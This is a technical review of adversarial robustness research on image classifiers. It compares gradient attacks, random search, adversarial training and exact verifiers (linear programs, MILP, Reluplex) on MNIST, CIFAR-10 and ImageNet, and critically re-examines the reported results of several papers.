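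The same kind of search works well when every pixel can change independently, probably because it has more directions to move in. A point in the pixel space of an MNIST digit is a peak only if no small change to any of the 784 pixels raises the loss. A search over three parameters has far fewer ways around a low peak. Engstrom and colleagues also suspect that the peaks are such an obstacle because there are so few parameters.

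Interpolation adds a smaller problem, which Bounja and Sakat (2026), in *Tangent incompleteness under coupled image transformations*, analyse. Suppose three neighbouring pixels have the values 0.3, 0.9 and 0.5. If the sampling point for the middle pixel moves a distance $t$ to the right, the interpolated value is $0.9 - 0.4t$. If it moves the same distance to the left, the value is $0.9 - 0.6t$. The average slope at the starting point is 0.1 per pixel to the right, which suggests that moving right brightens the pixel, but both movements darken it. The full change, for $t$ between −1 and 1, is

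$$0.1t - 0.5|t| ,$$

and a linear prediction contains only the first term.

These kinks can also interact when the image rotates and shifts at once. If a rotation moves a sampling point to the right and a shift moves it back to the left, the movements cancel, but adding their separate effects counts two darkenings. On 256 photographs, Bounja and Sakat predicted whether each of 16,384 transformations would change the label. Adding the separate effects gave the wrong prediction in 11.97% of cases, and accounting for the interaction reduced this to 10.23%. Estimating the slopes by running small trial transformations did slightly better, at 10.00%, but took more computation. The improvement is modest, so the kinks probably explain only part of why gradient searches fail.

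*Investigating the Semantic Robustness of CLIP-based Zero-Shot Anomaly Segmentation* (2024) reports the same difficulty in a different task, marking defects in photographs of objects. Its worst-case searches over hue and saturation generally did more damage than searches that also included rotation, which the paper attributes to a non-smooth surface for the rotation angle. If the allowed angles include zero, a perfect search over colour and angle together would do at least as much damage as one over colour alone, so such a result points to a weakness of the search.

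### Training on the worst of ten draws

Since ten random draws were the better attack, Engstrom and colleagues also trained with them. Each time they trained on an image, they transformed it in ten random ways, ran the network on all ten versions, and updated the weights on the one with the highest loss. This is adversarial training with a crude inner search. It took roughly six times as long as ordinary training because it needs ten forward passes and one backward pass instead of one of each. The table gives accuracy under grid search.

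| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.02% | 2.80% | 31.42% |
| One random transformation per image | 95.79% | 58.90% | 32.90% |
| Worst of ten | 97.32% | 69.17% | 52.76% |
| Worst of ten, from a wider range | 97.88% | 71.15% | 50.23% |

On MNIST, training on random transformations produced nearly all of the improvement, and training on the worst of ten added only 1.5 percentage points. Using the worst of ten helped more on photographs, adding about 10 points on CIFAR-10 and 20 on ImageNet. It also avoided a loss of accuracy on unmodified ImageNet images, where the network trained on the worst of ten scored 76.14% and the one trained on random transformations scored 65.96%.

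These results suggest that the control missing from the VENUS run would have done well, but they can't replace it, because Engstrom and colleagues used a different network and different transformations. They also transformed every image again at each step, whereas Kouvaros and Lomuscio added a fixed batch that made up about a seventh of the final training set. A fair test would keep that batch size and compare three sets: images from the solver, randomly transformed images, and randomly transformed images that the network misclassifies. If the solver's images did better than the third set, the advantage would have to come from which misclassified images the solver finds.

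Training against pixel noise did not protect against shifts and rotations. An MNIST network trained on PGD noise had 1.20% accuracy under grid search, compared with 26.02% for the ordinary network. This matters for VENUS because its perturbation layer can combine a shift with noise. If the noise is the main cause of a misclassification, adding that counterexample to the training set may do little for robustness to the shift.

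### Enumeration or a solver

The widest range in the VENUS experiments, up to nine pixels in each direction, contains 361 shifts. Running the network on all of them is already a complete check, as long as the pixels have no added noise. For 100 digits, this means 36,100 runs of a small network, which take seconds. Testing every shift also finds all the failing ones, which gives a developer more images for retraining than a single solver solution does.

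Combining shifts with brightness and contrast makes the list of images to check much longer. Even with 8-bit pixels, each of the 361 shifts can have up to 33 million pairs of brightness and contrast settings, for a total of up to about 12 billion images per digit. At 100,000 images a second, checking one digit would take up to about 34 hours. A MILP represents the same transformations with 361 binary variables for the shifts and two continuous variables for brightness and contrast, plus the variables that link them and those for the network.

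Random sampling can still find most failures in such a large space if they are common. When a share $q$ of the settings fails, $k$ independent draws find at least one failure with probability

$$1 - (1-q)^k .$$

If 1% of the settings fail, ten draws find a failure 9.6% of the time, and 775 draws almost always find one. If only 0.01% fail, 775 draws find one just 7.5% of the time. A solver is most useful for these rare failures, and it is the only one of these methods that can prove none remain when the parameters vary continuously. But such failures may not help much in training, because an image that represents one setting in ten thousand has little effect on average accuracy.

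For rotations and fractional shifts, the solver's advantage is smaller because its encodings are approximate and can return false images. Pei and colleagues made it possible to list every distinct rotation by having each new pixel copy the nearest old one instead of blending several. The image then changes only when some pixel switches to a new source, so a 224 × 224 photograph has at most 95,496 distinct rotations within 2° in either direction. Checking them on VGG-19, a large ImageNet classifier, took about 12 minutes per photograph, compared with 5 seconds for brightness changes. Blending would make the list longer because each pixel can pass through many more values.

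VeriVis also found up to 64.8 times as many brightness failures as a gradient-based search. This ratio counts failing settings, and VeriVis lists all of them, so it would still be large if the gradient search had found one failure in every vulnerable image.

Pei and colleagues retrained VGG-16, a similar classifier, on failures from this enumeration. On ten randomly chosen photographs, retraining cut the number of failing settings by up to 60.2%. In one version, the training failures came from the same ten photographs, which makes overfitting likely, but the number also fell by up to about 60% when the failures came from other photographs. This 2017 result is stronger evidence for retraining on failures found by complete search than the VENUS run is, because the network was much larger and some of the tests used photographs not used in retraining. But ten photographs are few, and the retrained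 network was compared only with the original, so retraining on random transformations might have worked as well.

### Later training for geometric robustness

Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, put a verifier into the training loop without asking it for counterexamples. For each batch, their method draws a random setting $\theta$ and takes a small range around it, from $\theta - r$ to $\theta + r$. A fast verifier, FGV, computes the lowest and highest value of every pixel over that range and carries these intervals through the network. The result is a pessimistic set of scores $\hat f$, with the lower bound for the correct class and the upper bound for every other class. With $\ell$ as the usual classification loss and $y$ as the correct label, training minimises

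$$\kappa\,\ell\big(f(T[\theta](x)),\, y\big) + (1-\kappa)\,\ell\big(\hat f(T[\theta-r,\,\theta+r](x)),\, y\big) .$$

The weight $\kappa$ balances accuracy on the transformed image against the bound for the whole range. The bounds can include images that no transformation in the range produces, but these only make the training goal stricter than necessary. FGV is fast enough for training, since it certifies an MNIST digit for rotations of up to 30° in under a millisecond.

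After this training, FGV proved 89.8% of the 10,000 MNIST test digits robust to shifts of up to two pixels along each axis. For the comparison network, trained with PGD and random transformations, DeepG proved 77% of 100 digits robust. For a mixture of small changes in scale, angle, contrast and brightness, the figures were 92.6% and 34%. Clean accuracy stayed around 99% in all four cases.

These comparisons differ in both training and verifier, so the improvement can't be attributed to training alone. For MNIST rotations of up to 30°, Yang and colleagues report 94.2% for their method and 86% for the comparison network. The lower figure may partly reflect a loose proof rather than a fragile network. The method's accuracy was low on harder images. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, a seven-layer network reached 26.0% clean accuracy and 13.1% certified accuracy for rotations of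 up to 5°.

Other methods search for difficult transformations without providing a proof. *ARoFace* (2024) trains face recognition on badly aligned faces, using PGD to choose spatial transformations that raise the loss. A weak search can still supply useful training images, as worst-of-ten training showed, but failing to find a bad alignment is poor evidence of robustness. *Geometrically Constrained and Token-Based Probabilistic Spatial Transformers* (2025) instead adds a component that learns to straighten the image before classification, and reports better robustness than a plain classifier in tests that include photographs of moths.

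Much larger training sets have not removed the problem. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) moved the crop window within ImageNet photographs by whole pixels, which imitates a slight turn of the camera. They tested DINOv2, which learned from a very large image collection, and open-CLIP, which learned from about two billion images. The worst one-pixel shift changed DINOv2's label for 6.6% of photographs and open-CLIP's for 14.6%. At nine pixels, these shares rose to 15.8% and 34.8%. A random one-pixel shift changed DINOv2's label 2.4% of the time, so the gap between average and worst-case behaviour remains even for tiny shifts.

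Their remedy needs no retraining. A fixed rule scores every possible crop of the incoming image and passes only the highest-scoring one to the network. Two images that differ by a one-pixel shift share most of their crops, so the rule usually selects the same crop from both. One version of the rule computes the score with a filter of random numbers, which can't recognise objects. With that version, a one-pixel shift could change DINOv2's label for 1.3% of photographs, down from 6.6%, and accuracy fell from 84.11% to 82.66%.

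## Fine-tuning on linear-program examples compared with L-BFGS examples

In 2016, Bastani and colleagues had already compared solver-made training images with images from a gradient-based attack, for pixel noise instead of shifts and brightness. They fine-tuned one MNIST classifier on adversarial examples from a linear program and, separately, on examples from L-BFGS, then measured each resulting network with both methods. (Fine-tuning here means retraining at a reduced learning rate.)

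### Searching a single linear region

An exact search for the nearest adversarial example has to consider both states of every undecided ReLU. Bastani and colleagues avoid this by fixing each ReLU to the state it has at the original image $x^*$. For a neuron with input $z$ and output $y$, where $z^*$ is its input at the original image, the constraints become

$$\begin{cases} z \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ y = 0 & \text{if } z^* \le 0, \\ z \ge 0 \ \text{ and } \ y = z & \text{if } z^* > 0. \end{cases}$$

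For max pooling, they similarly fix which input is the largest. The images that keep every neuron in its original state form a convex set with flat faces, called a linear region, because every score is a linear function of the pixels there, plus a constant. The search then needs no binary variables and becomes a linear program:

$$\text{minimise } \varepsilon \quad \text{subject to} \quad |x_i - x^*_i| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every pixel } i, \qquad f_t(x) \ge f_j(x) \ \text{ for every class } j \ne t,$$

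together with the constraints that describe the network inside the region. The target $t$ is the class with the second-highest score at $x^*$. Trying every wrong class would be more thorough, but they use only this one to save time.

The formula printed in Bastani and colleagues' paper swaps the two outputs, giving $y = z$ when $z^* \le 0$ and $y = 0$ when $z^* > 0$. A program built that way would block every positive signal and describe a different network. A reviewer pointed out the swap, but the published version still has it. The surrounding text gives the right rule, which is to keep whichever case the original image satisfies, so the mistake is probably confined to the formula.

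Bastani and colleagues call this a convex restriction because it removes images, whereas the relaxations that other tools use for rotations add false ones. Each solution still meets all the network's exact constraints, so, barring ties and rounding errors, the classifier mislabels it. But the solver may miss a closer adversarial example in another region or with another target class, so the distance it returns is only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest one. For the same reason, a program with no solution doesn't prove that the classifier is robust.

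A classifier with a single-pixel input $x$ shows both limits. Let class A always score 0.75, and let class B score $x + 8\max(0,\, 0.4 - x)$. At $x^* = 0.5$ the ReLU is inactive, B scores 0.5, and A wins. The linear program fixes the ReLU's output at 0 and searches only $x \ge 0.4$, where B scores $x$. B ties A at $x = 0.75$, so the program returns a distance of 0.25. Darkening the pixel to 0.35 also raises B's score to 0.75, at a distance of only 0.15, but the program excludes this point because the ReLU is active there. If A always scored 1.1 instead, the linear program would have no solution, even though B would win at any pixel value below 0.3.

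### Searching more regions

Later work extended the search beyond one region. In *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, Croce and Hein (2018) point out that the original image's region may contain no adversarial example, or may not contain the nearest one. Solving the problem in every region would give the exact answer, but the number of regions grows exponentially with network size. They instead pick random points near the original image and near the best examples found so far, and solve the problem in each point's region, up to 1,531 regions per image. They measure distance in $L_2$ (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes), which makes each problem a quadratic program rather than a linear one. On two small MNIST networks, their search matched the exact minimum distance for all 50 test images.

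*Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (Croce, Rauber and Hein, 2019) extended the search to networks with more than 2.8 million neurons by checking 400 or 500 regions per image with a fast approximate solver. The exact problem is still hard enough to test new solver methods. *FormuEvo* (2026), which uses a language model to look for formulations that solvers can handle faster, includes it among its test problems.

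### Adding constraints only when needed

The linear program for one image has at least one inequality for every ReLU, and solving it with all of them took more than two minutes. Most of these inequalities don't affect the answer, because the nearest adversarial example is usually far from most faces of the region they bound. Bastani and colleagues therefore started with only the equations and added inequalities when the solver's solution violated them.

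The first solution is the original image itself, which satisfies all the ReLU constraints and breaks only the requirement that class $t$ score higher than the correct class. The program adds that requirement and finds the nearest image, ignoring the region's boundary. If this image puts some neurons in the wrong state, the program adds the inequalities for those neurons and solves again. It stops when the solution satisfies all the remaining constraints.

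The result is exact for the restricted problem. Leaving out constraints cannot increase the minimum distance, so a solution that meets all of them anyway must be optimal. In the worst case, the program has to add every constraint. In practice, the time per image fell to about 1.5 seconds, roughly the same as for L-BFGS. At that speed, processing the 60,000 MNIST training images one after another takes 25 hours, compared with at least 83 days at two minutes each.

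### Adversarial frequency and severity

Bastani and colleagues summarise a network's robustness with two numbers. Let $\rho(x)$ be the $L_\infty$ distance from an image to the nearest one with a different label. Adversarial frequency is the share of images for which this distance is at most $\varepsilon$, and adversarial severity is the average distance for those images:

$$\phi(\varepsilon) = \Pr[\rho(x) \le \varepsilon], \qquad \mu(\varepsilon) = \mathbb{E}[\rho(x) \mid \rho(x) \le \varepsilon].$$

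They set $\varepsilon$ to 20 of the 255 brightness levels, or about 0.078 on a scale from 0 to 1. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) still lists both measures. Tjeng and colleagues credit the 2016 paper with the related idea of adversarial test accuracy, also called worst-case accuracy, which counts an image as a failure if the classifier mislabels the original. Adversarial frequency compares the classifier's label for each changed image with its label for the original, so mislabeling the original doesn't automatically count as a failure.

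A lower severity is worse, but severity can also fall when a network improves. Suppose two images have adversarial examples at distances of 5 and 15 levels, which gives a severity of 10. If fine-tuning moves the second example out to 25, beyond the threshold of 20, it no longer counts and the severity drops to 5, although no adversarial example has moved closer. A reviewer raised this problem and suggested averaging over all images, with 0 for those beyond the threshold, but the average in this example would still fall, from 10 to 2.5. Counting every distance above 20 as 20 would work better, because the average would then rise from 10 to 12.5.

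Both methods return real adversarial examples, so each gives an upper bound on $\rho$ and a lower bound on the true frequency. When they are compared on a single network, the method with the higher frequency is therefore closer to the true value.

### Results on LeNet

The classifier was LeNet, a small convolutional network from 1998, with ReLUs in place of its original sigmoids. In each round of fine-tuning, Bastani and colleagues searched for an adversarial example for each original training image, added the ones they found to the training set, and continued training. The table shows the results on the MNIST test set.

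| Network | Clean accuracy | Frequency, L-BFGS | Frequency, linear program | Severity, L-BFGS | Severity, linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.08% | 1.32% | 7.15% | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| L-BFGS examples, one round | 99.14% | 1.02% | 6.89% | 11.0 | 12.3 |
| L-BFGS examples, two rounds | 99.15% | 0.99% | 6.97% | 10.9 | 12.4 |
| Linear-program examples, one round | 99.17% | 1.18% | 5.40% | 12.8 | 12.2 |
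| Linear-program examples, two rounds | 99.23% | 1.12% | 5.03% | 12.2 | 11.7 |

The linear program found four to seven times as many vulnerable images as L-BFGS on every network. Two rounds of fine-tuning on its examples reduced the frequency of vulnerable images, as measured by the linear program, by 30%. Severity by the same measure also fell, from 12.4 to 11.7. A lower value is worse, but the drop may only mean that the more distant examples had moved beyond the threshold. With distances capped at 20, the average distance was 19.46 levels for the original network, 19.47 after L-BFGS fine-tuning and 19.58 after linear-program fine-tuning. These changes are small because LeNet was already robust at this threshold for most images.

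### Does the network overfit to the attack?

Bastani and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on L-BFGS examples made the network overfit to L-BFGS. Two rounds reduced the frequency of adversarial examples by a quarter when measured with L-BFGS, but by only 2.5%, from 715 test images to 697, when measured with the linear program. A developer who checked the result with L-BFGS alone would therefore have reported a clear gain that almost disappears under a stronger search. Croce and colleagues describe this as a recurring pattern, in which simple attacks often fail against a defence built to stop them and stronger attacks then break it.

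The claim that the other network learned both kinds of example is weaker. Fine-tuning on linear-program examples reduced the L-BFGS count from 132 images to 112, a drop of 15%. But those 20 images are only about as many as the 18 that L-BFGS fine-tuning removed from the linear program's count. At the 20-level threshold, each network also did best under the method that supplied its training examples. But at smaller distances, the linear-program network had fewer failures than the L-BFGS network even when measured with L-BFGS, which supports Bastani and colleagues.

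The largest improvement in the table, from 7.15% to 5.03%, comes from testing a network with the same method used to train it, a practice Bastani and colleagues warn against. One of their reviewers raised the same objection. The linear program's count can fall because the nearest adversarial examples have moved farther away, or because they have moved into a neighbouring linear region, which this method does not search. Only the first change makes the network more robust. Distinguishing between the two would require a third method, such as PGD or an exact solver.

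"Overfitting" may also be the wrong diagnosis for the L-BFGS network. Its own measure improved by only 33 images in 10,000, so the added examples may have been too weak to change the network much. Differences between the two sets of training examples make this plausible.

### Different margins and distances

Rounding to whole pixel values can undo a misclassification, so Bastani and colleagues required the wrong class to lead by a margin. The margin was 3.0 for the linear program and 0.15 for L-BFGS. In softmax probabilities, a lead of 3.0 makes the wrong class at least 20 times as likely as any other class, while a lead of 0.15 makes it only about 1.16 times as likely. The linear program's training examples therefore lay much farther past the decision boundary.

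They explain that L-BFGS found far fewer adversarial examples with a larger margin, and that a small margin improved robustness less. The margin itself therefore seems to affect how much a network gains from fine-tuning, and some of the difference between 6.97% and 5.03% may come from the linear program's margin being 20 times as large. Running the linear program with a margin of 0.15 would have shown how much.

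Rounding may have weakened the L-BFGS examples further. The paper reports rounding errors on 8.3% of the adversarial examples found on the MNIST training set. The sentence giving this figure doesn't name the method, but it begins "With this choice" and directly follows the choice of 0.15 for L-BFGS. The paper has also already said that a margin eliminates the problem for the linear program. The figure therefore most likely describes L-BFGS examples with a margin of 0.15 rather than linear-program examples. If so, about one in twelve of the L-BFGS images would have lost its wrong label when saved.

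The two searches may also have minimised different distances. Szegedy and colleagues defined their problem with the $L_2$ distance, whereas Bastani and colleagues describe L-BFGS with the $L_\infty$ distance and score both methods by it. They ran L-BFGS with a tool from Tabacof and Valle's *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (2015), which doesn't specify the norm. Suppose the tool minimises $L_2$ and two changes to an image would each fool the classifier. Changing 9 pixels by 30 levels each gives an $L_2$ distance of 90, while changing 100 pixels by 10 levels each gives 100. The tool would choose the first, whose $L_\infty$ distance of 30 is above the 20-level threshold, and the image would count as robust even though the second change has an $L_\infty$ distance of only 10.

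Results on other networks suggest that L-BFGS is a reasonable method when judged by $L_2$. Croce and Hein found that its changes were on average 27% larger than the exact minimum on one small MNIST network and 2% larger on another, although the worst was 2.3 times the minimum. Those networks were smaller than LeNet, so these results don't show how much of the gap in the table comes from the distance measure.

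One reviewer also complained that the paper did not confirm that the L-BFGS baseline worked as intended. The FGSM result gives some reason for concern, because FGSM with a step of 20 levels found an adversarial example for only one of the 10,000 test images, compared with 715 for the linear program. Within a linear region, ignoring its boundary, the linear program's solution is nearly the FGSM step when $t$ is the only serious alternative label. A step of 20 levels usually leaves the region, so FGSM can fail where the linear program succeeds, but such a low success rate is surprising.

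### An accuracy gap of eight images

The two fine-tuned networks have clean accuracies of 99.15% and 99.23%, or 85 and 77 errors on 10,000 test images. This gap of eight images is too small to show that linear-program examples are better for clean accuracy. Suppose there are 40 test images that only one of the networks classifies correctly. If each network is equally likely to be correct on each of these images, a gap of eight or more appears by chance about 27% of the time. Bastani and colleagues report no repeated runs, so the variation between runs of the same procedure is also unknown.

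The gain over the original network, which made 92 errors, also lacks a control. Extra training at a lower learning rate can improve accuracy without any new images, and the paper reports no network that received only the extra training. In earlier MNIST experiments by Szegedy and colleagues, a small fully connected network reached a test error below 1.2% with adversarial examples in its training set, compared with 1.6% without them. But they saw an improvement only when they also generated adversarial versions of the hidden layers' outputs.

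The difference in frequency is much harder to attribute to chance. By the linear program's measure, the two networks differ by 194 images, several times what the choice of test images alone would normally produce. The second round of L-BFGS fine-tuning changed this count by only eight images, which suggests that ordinary variation in training is small, although a second round is not an independent run. The networks do seem to differ under this measure, but the unequal margins make it unclear whether the solver is the cause.

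### A larger network on CIFAR-10

Bastani and colleagues also applied the method to a 23-layer network-in-network classifier for CIFAR-10. They ran one round of fine-tuning and made no comparison with L-BFGS. Solving the linear program took 10 to 15 seconds per image on eight processor cores. At that rate, a pass over the 50,000 training images would take about six to nine days.

| CIFAR-10 network | Clean accuracy | Frequency, linear program | Severity, linear program |
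|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.31% | 61.5% | 2.82 |
| Linear-program examples, one round | 90.35% | 59.6% | 3.88 |

Frequency fell by 1.9 percentage points, but the network made 96 more errors on unmodified test images, an increase of 11%. The 2016 paper describes the two clean accuracies as similar. In a later short version, *Measuring Neural Net Robustness*, Bastani, Ioannou and colleagues state that accuracy also fell.

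Frequency at 20 levels is a poor measure of progress here. The adversarial examples were on average only 2.82 levels away, so their distance could increase several times without changing the frequency. Severity rose by more than a third, and the average distance, with distances capped at 20, rose from 9.4 to 10.4 levels. By that measure, this network gained more than LeNet did, though its adversarial examples were still very close.

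The 61.5% figure probably also greatly underestimates how many images are vulnerable. If most of the examples found lie within a few levels of the original, it would be odd for the other 38.5% of images to be robust to changes of up to 20 levels. A deep network divides the space of images into many small linear regions, so the program may often have found no adversarial example because the image's region was too small to contain one. A drop of 1.9 points could then mean that slightly fewer regions contained an adversarial example, even if just as many images had one nearby.

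## Measuring gradient attacks against provably nearest adversarial examples

Neither L-BFGS nor the linear program of Bastani and colleagues can be used to tell how much closer another adversarial example might be. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), Carlini, Katz and colleagues measured this gap by starting from an attack's example and using Reluplex, a complete verifier, to find the nearest adversarial example to within a small tolerance. Knowing the minimum distance let them judge the attack. It also let them judge adversarial training, since a defence that moves the nearest example farther away protects against every attack, including future ones.

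### Bisecting to the nearest example

The starting point is the CW attack, named after Carlini and Wagner. For an image $x$ and a chosen wrong label $t$, it looks for an image $x'$ that minimises

$$d(x, x') + c\,\max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} f_i(x') - f_t(x'),\; 0\Big) ,$$

where $d$ is the distance and $c$ a weight. The second term is 0 once $t$ scores at least as high as every other class. It uses the raw scores where L-BFGS uses the loss.

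Suppose the attack finds an example at distance $\delta_{\max}$. The nearest one can't be farther away than that, but it could be arbitrarily close to $x$, so the lower limit $\delta_{\min}$ starts at 0. The verifier then checks the midpoint: does any image within this distance get the label $t$? If it returns such an image, that image's distance becomes the new $\delta_{\max}$. If it proves that none exists, the midpoint becomes the new $\delta_{\min}$. Each answer at least halves the interval. With invented numbers and a tolerance of 0.01, a run might go like this:

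| Query | Distance checked | Answer | Nearest example lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | Attack's example at 0.200 | 0 and 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.100 | None exists | 0.100 and 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.150 | Example at 0.148 | 0.100 and 0.148 |
| 3 | 0.124 | None exists | 0.124 and 0.148 |
| 4 | 0.136 | Example at 0.136 | 0.124 and 0.136 |
| 5 | 0.130 | None exists | 0.130 and 0.136 |

The interval is now 0.006 wide, so the search stops and returns the example at 0.136. The attack's distance of 0.200 is 47% to 54% greater than the true minimum.

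Carlini and colleagues stopped searching when the gap between the lower and upper limits on the distance reached 0.001. This takes up to six queries from a starting distance of 0.042 and up to eight from 0.211. Each query takes a lot of computation, so it helps to start with an attack that finds a close adversarial example. If a query times out, neither limit moves, and the closest example found so far may not be the nearest one that exists.

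Reluplex could only handle the $L_\infty$ distance. To also measure the $L_1$ distance, the sum of the absolute pixel changes, they rewrote the absolute value as $|a| = \max(0, 2a) - a$. This added one ReLU per pixel, or 784 for an MNIST digit, and slowed the searches.

### Ninety searches per network

Carlini and colleagues tested a fully connected MNIST network with 24 neurons in each hidden layer, fewer than 100 neurons in total, and 97% accuracy. They trained a second copy with PGD adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues describe it. They picked ten test digits arbitrarily and searched for the nearest adversarial example with each of the nine wrong labels, for a total of 90 searches per network and distance metric. The table covers only the searches that finished.

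| Training, distance | Finished, of 90 | Average distance, CW attack | Average distance, nearest | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, $L_\infty$ | 38 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, $L_1$ | 6 | 1.94 | 1.731 | 34.9% |
| PGD, $L_\infty$ | 81 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| PGD, $L_1$ | 64 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

(The last column averages the percentage gap of each search, so it differs from the gap between the two average distances.)

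Excluding the row with six finished searches, the attack came within about 12% of the minimum distance on average. Carlini and colleagues take this as support for Mądry and colleagues' conjecture that no other attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD.

The attack sometimes did much worse than its average. In many cases, the nearest example was 30% or 40% closer than the one the attack found. For one digit, a 9, the nearest examples on the PGD-trained network were between 21% and 47% closer. When the attack did badly for one wrong label, it often did badly for the others too. In the most extreme cases, the gradient at first led away from the nearest example, and the attack settled in a worse local minimum. A small step from the original image towards the nearest example was enough for gradient descent to find it, but random steps didn't help much, so restarting the attack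 from random points is not a reliable fix for these cases.

Because of the time-outs, the measured gap also describes mainly digits with a close adversarial example. For the 52 unfinished $L_\infty$ searches on the ordinary network, the attack's average distance works out at about 0.078, nearly twice that for the finished ones. The paper also gives an average gap of 6.0% over all 90 searches, but for the unfinished searches this figure uses the closest example found before the time-out. Those examples were only about 2% closer than the attack's, and it is unknown how much closer the searches would have got with more time.

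### A factor of 4.2 from PGD training

For the defence, Carlini and colleagues compared the 35 $L_\infty$ searches that finished on both networks. The average distance to the nearest example rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. (The paper also calls this an improvement "by an average of 423%", but that is the ratio. The increase is 323%.)

Measuring with the attack alone would have led to the same conclusion, since its average distance rose from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3. Its gap to the minimum was about 12% before PGD training and 11% after. If training had only made gradient searches less effective, the attack's distance would have grown much more than the true minimum. By contrast, most of the gain from fine-tuning on L-BFGS examples disappeared when measured with a stronger search.

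PGD training didn't help every digit. In 7 of the 35 cases the nearest example moved closer, by 12.8% on average.

For the images and labels that Carlini and colleagues checked, the proofs hold against any future attack, provided Reluplex itself made no mistake. The results are hard to generalise because they come from ten digits, one tiny architecture and one PGD-trained copy. The 35 cases are not independent, because up to nine of them share an image. They also include only searches that finished on the ordinary network, which favours digits that already had a close adversarial example and so had more room to improve. Over all 90 searches, the attack's average distance rose with PGD training from 0.063 to 0.219, a factor of only 3.5. It seems safe to conclude that PGD training made this network more robust, but the factor of 4.2 is unlikely to hold elsewhere.

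Robustness also depends on the distance to the nearest adversarial example across all nine wrong labels for each digit. The paper reports averages over the labels instead. An attack that is 30% off for one label may still find the overall nearest example with another label, so its gap for the overall nearest example could be smaller or larger than 12%.

### How many vulnerable images PGD misses

Tjeng and colleagues instead fixed $\varepsilon$ and ran their MILP verifier on all 10,000 test images, which shows how many images had an adversarial example that PGD missed.

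Most of their networks were trained with certified training methods, which minimise a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss. In the table, a test image is vulnerable if the network classified the original correctly and the solver or PGD found an adversarial example. All the counts follow from the published error rates.

| Network | $\varepsilon$ | Vulnerable images found | Missed by PGD | Undecided |
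|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MNIST* | | | | |
| Small convolutional, PGD training | 0.1 | 325 | 11 (3%) | 300 |
| Fully connected, PGD training | 0.1 | 572 | 71 (12%) | 0 |
| Fully connected, certified | 0.1 | 1,018 | 285 (28%) | 1,645 |
| Large convolutional, certified | 0.1 | 154 | 11 (7%) | 1 |
| Small convolutional, certified | 0.1 | 249 | 27 (11%) | 0 |
| Small convolutional, certified | 0.2 | 645 | 114 (18%) | 0 |
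| Small convolutional, certified | 0.3 | 1,439 | 309 (21%) | 0 |
| Large convolutional, certified | 0.3 | 1,296 | 442 (34%) | 7 |
| Small convolutional, certified | 0.4 | 2,285 | 976 (43%) | 0 |
| *CIFAR-10* | | | | |
| Small convolutional, certified | 2/255 | 1,070 | 161 (15%) | 36 |
| Residual network, certified | 8/255 | 436 | 77 (18%) | 31 |

On every network, the solver found an adversarial example for every image on which PGD succeeded, and for some on which PGD failed. On the small convolutional MNIST networks with certified training, the share PGD missed rose from 11% at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ to 43% at $\varepsilon = 0.4$.

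PGD succeeds only if its random starting point lies in a part of the allowed box from which the gradient leads to an adversarial example. Tjeng and colleagues expected this part to be small when the nearest adversarial example is close to the edge of the box, which would explain why PGD's misses cluster in those cases. They gave PGD only one random start per image when they analyzed these misses, so more starts would probably have reduced their number.

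If an attack's distances are 12% too long, then at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ it misses the images whose nearest adversarial example lies between about 0.089 and 0.1. The same 12% gap can therefore mean many missed images or hardly any, depending on how many fall in that band. Tjeng and colleagues point out that a network could appear robust to PGD if its training pushed as many adversarial examples as possible into the band.

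The two PGD-trained networks show small gaps, but only the fully connected one has an exact count. The solver ran out of time on 300 images for the convolutional network, so PGD may have missed as many as 311. Verifying this network averaged 136 seconds per image, compared with 3.5 seconds for the same architecture after certified training. About 546 of its 4,804 ReLUs remained undecided for a typical image, compared with 121 in the certified network.

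This is consistent with the results from Reluplex, which finished 81 searches on the PGD-trained network and only 38 on the ordinary one, because the comparisons are different. PGD training made a network easier to verify than ordinary training did, and certified training made one easier still. Carlini and colleagues looked for an explanation by counting the ReLUs that change state between an image and its adversarial example, but found no significant difference between their two networks. That count may not reflect how hard a network is to verify, because a verifier has to deal with every ReLU that could change state anywhere in the box.

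### What exact examples can add to training

On the ordinary network of Carlini and colleagues, the nearest adversarial example was on average 0.004 closer to the original image than the one the attack found. That difference is one brightness level out of 255, and saving an image can already move each pixel by half a level. Replacing the attack's examples with the nearest ones would therefore have changed the training images very little. On the PGD-trained network, the average difference was 0.018, or between four and five levels.

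The nearest adversarial example is also a poor choice for training because the network scores the wrong class only slightly above the correct one there. A developer who wants training images from a solver should instead ask for the image within $\varepsilon$ that gives the wrong class its largest lead, and use the minimum distance to evaluate the retrained network. This is an inference from the measurements of Carlini and colleagues and Tjeng and colleagues, since neither group trained a network on its exact examples.

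Exact search can add more when the attack finds no error. In the network with $\varepsilon = 0.4$, PGD left 6,078 test images apparently robust, but 976 of them had an adversarial example. If the same rate holds for the training images, a solver would find a new error in about one of every six images that survive PGD. At an average of 5 seconds per image, each new error would take about half a minute of solving. On the PGD-trained convolutional network, PGD left 9,590 images apparently robust, and the solver found errors in 11 of them, or one in 872. At 136 seconds per image, each new error would take about 33 hours of solving.

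Exact examples thus seem most promising for networks that weren't trained on PGD examples. Tjeng and colleagues didn't test a PGD-trained network at a large $\varepsilon$, so they leave open whether the gap would grow there too. New errors might also be hard to learn from, because the network with $\varepsilon = 0.4$ already misclassifies about a quarter of unmodified digits, and further training on difficult images could raise that share.

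### The gap in 2026

Verifiers can now handle far larger networks than the ones in these experiments. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part in that year's edition of the annual verifier competition. The 2026 edition lists thirteen tools. One of them, SuperSimple, is useful for measuring the gap because it only runs PGD, then tries to prove the property with a quick bound, and stops if both fail.

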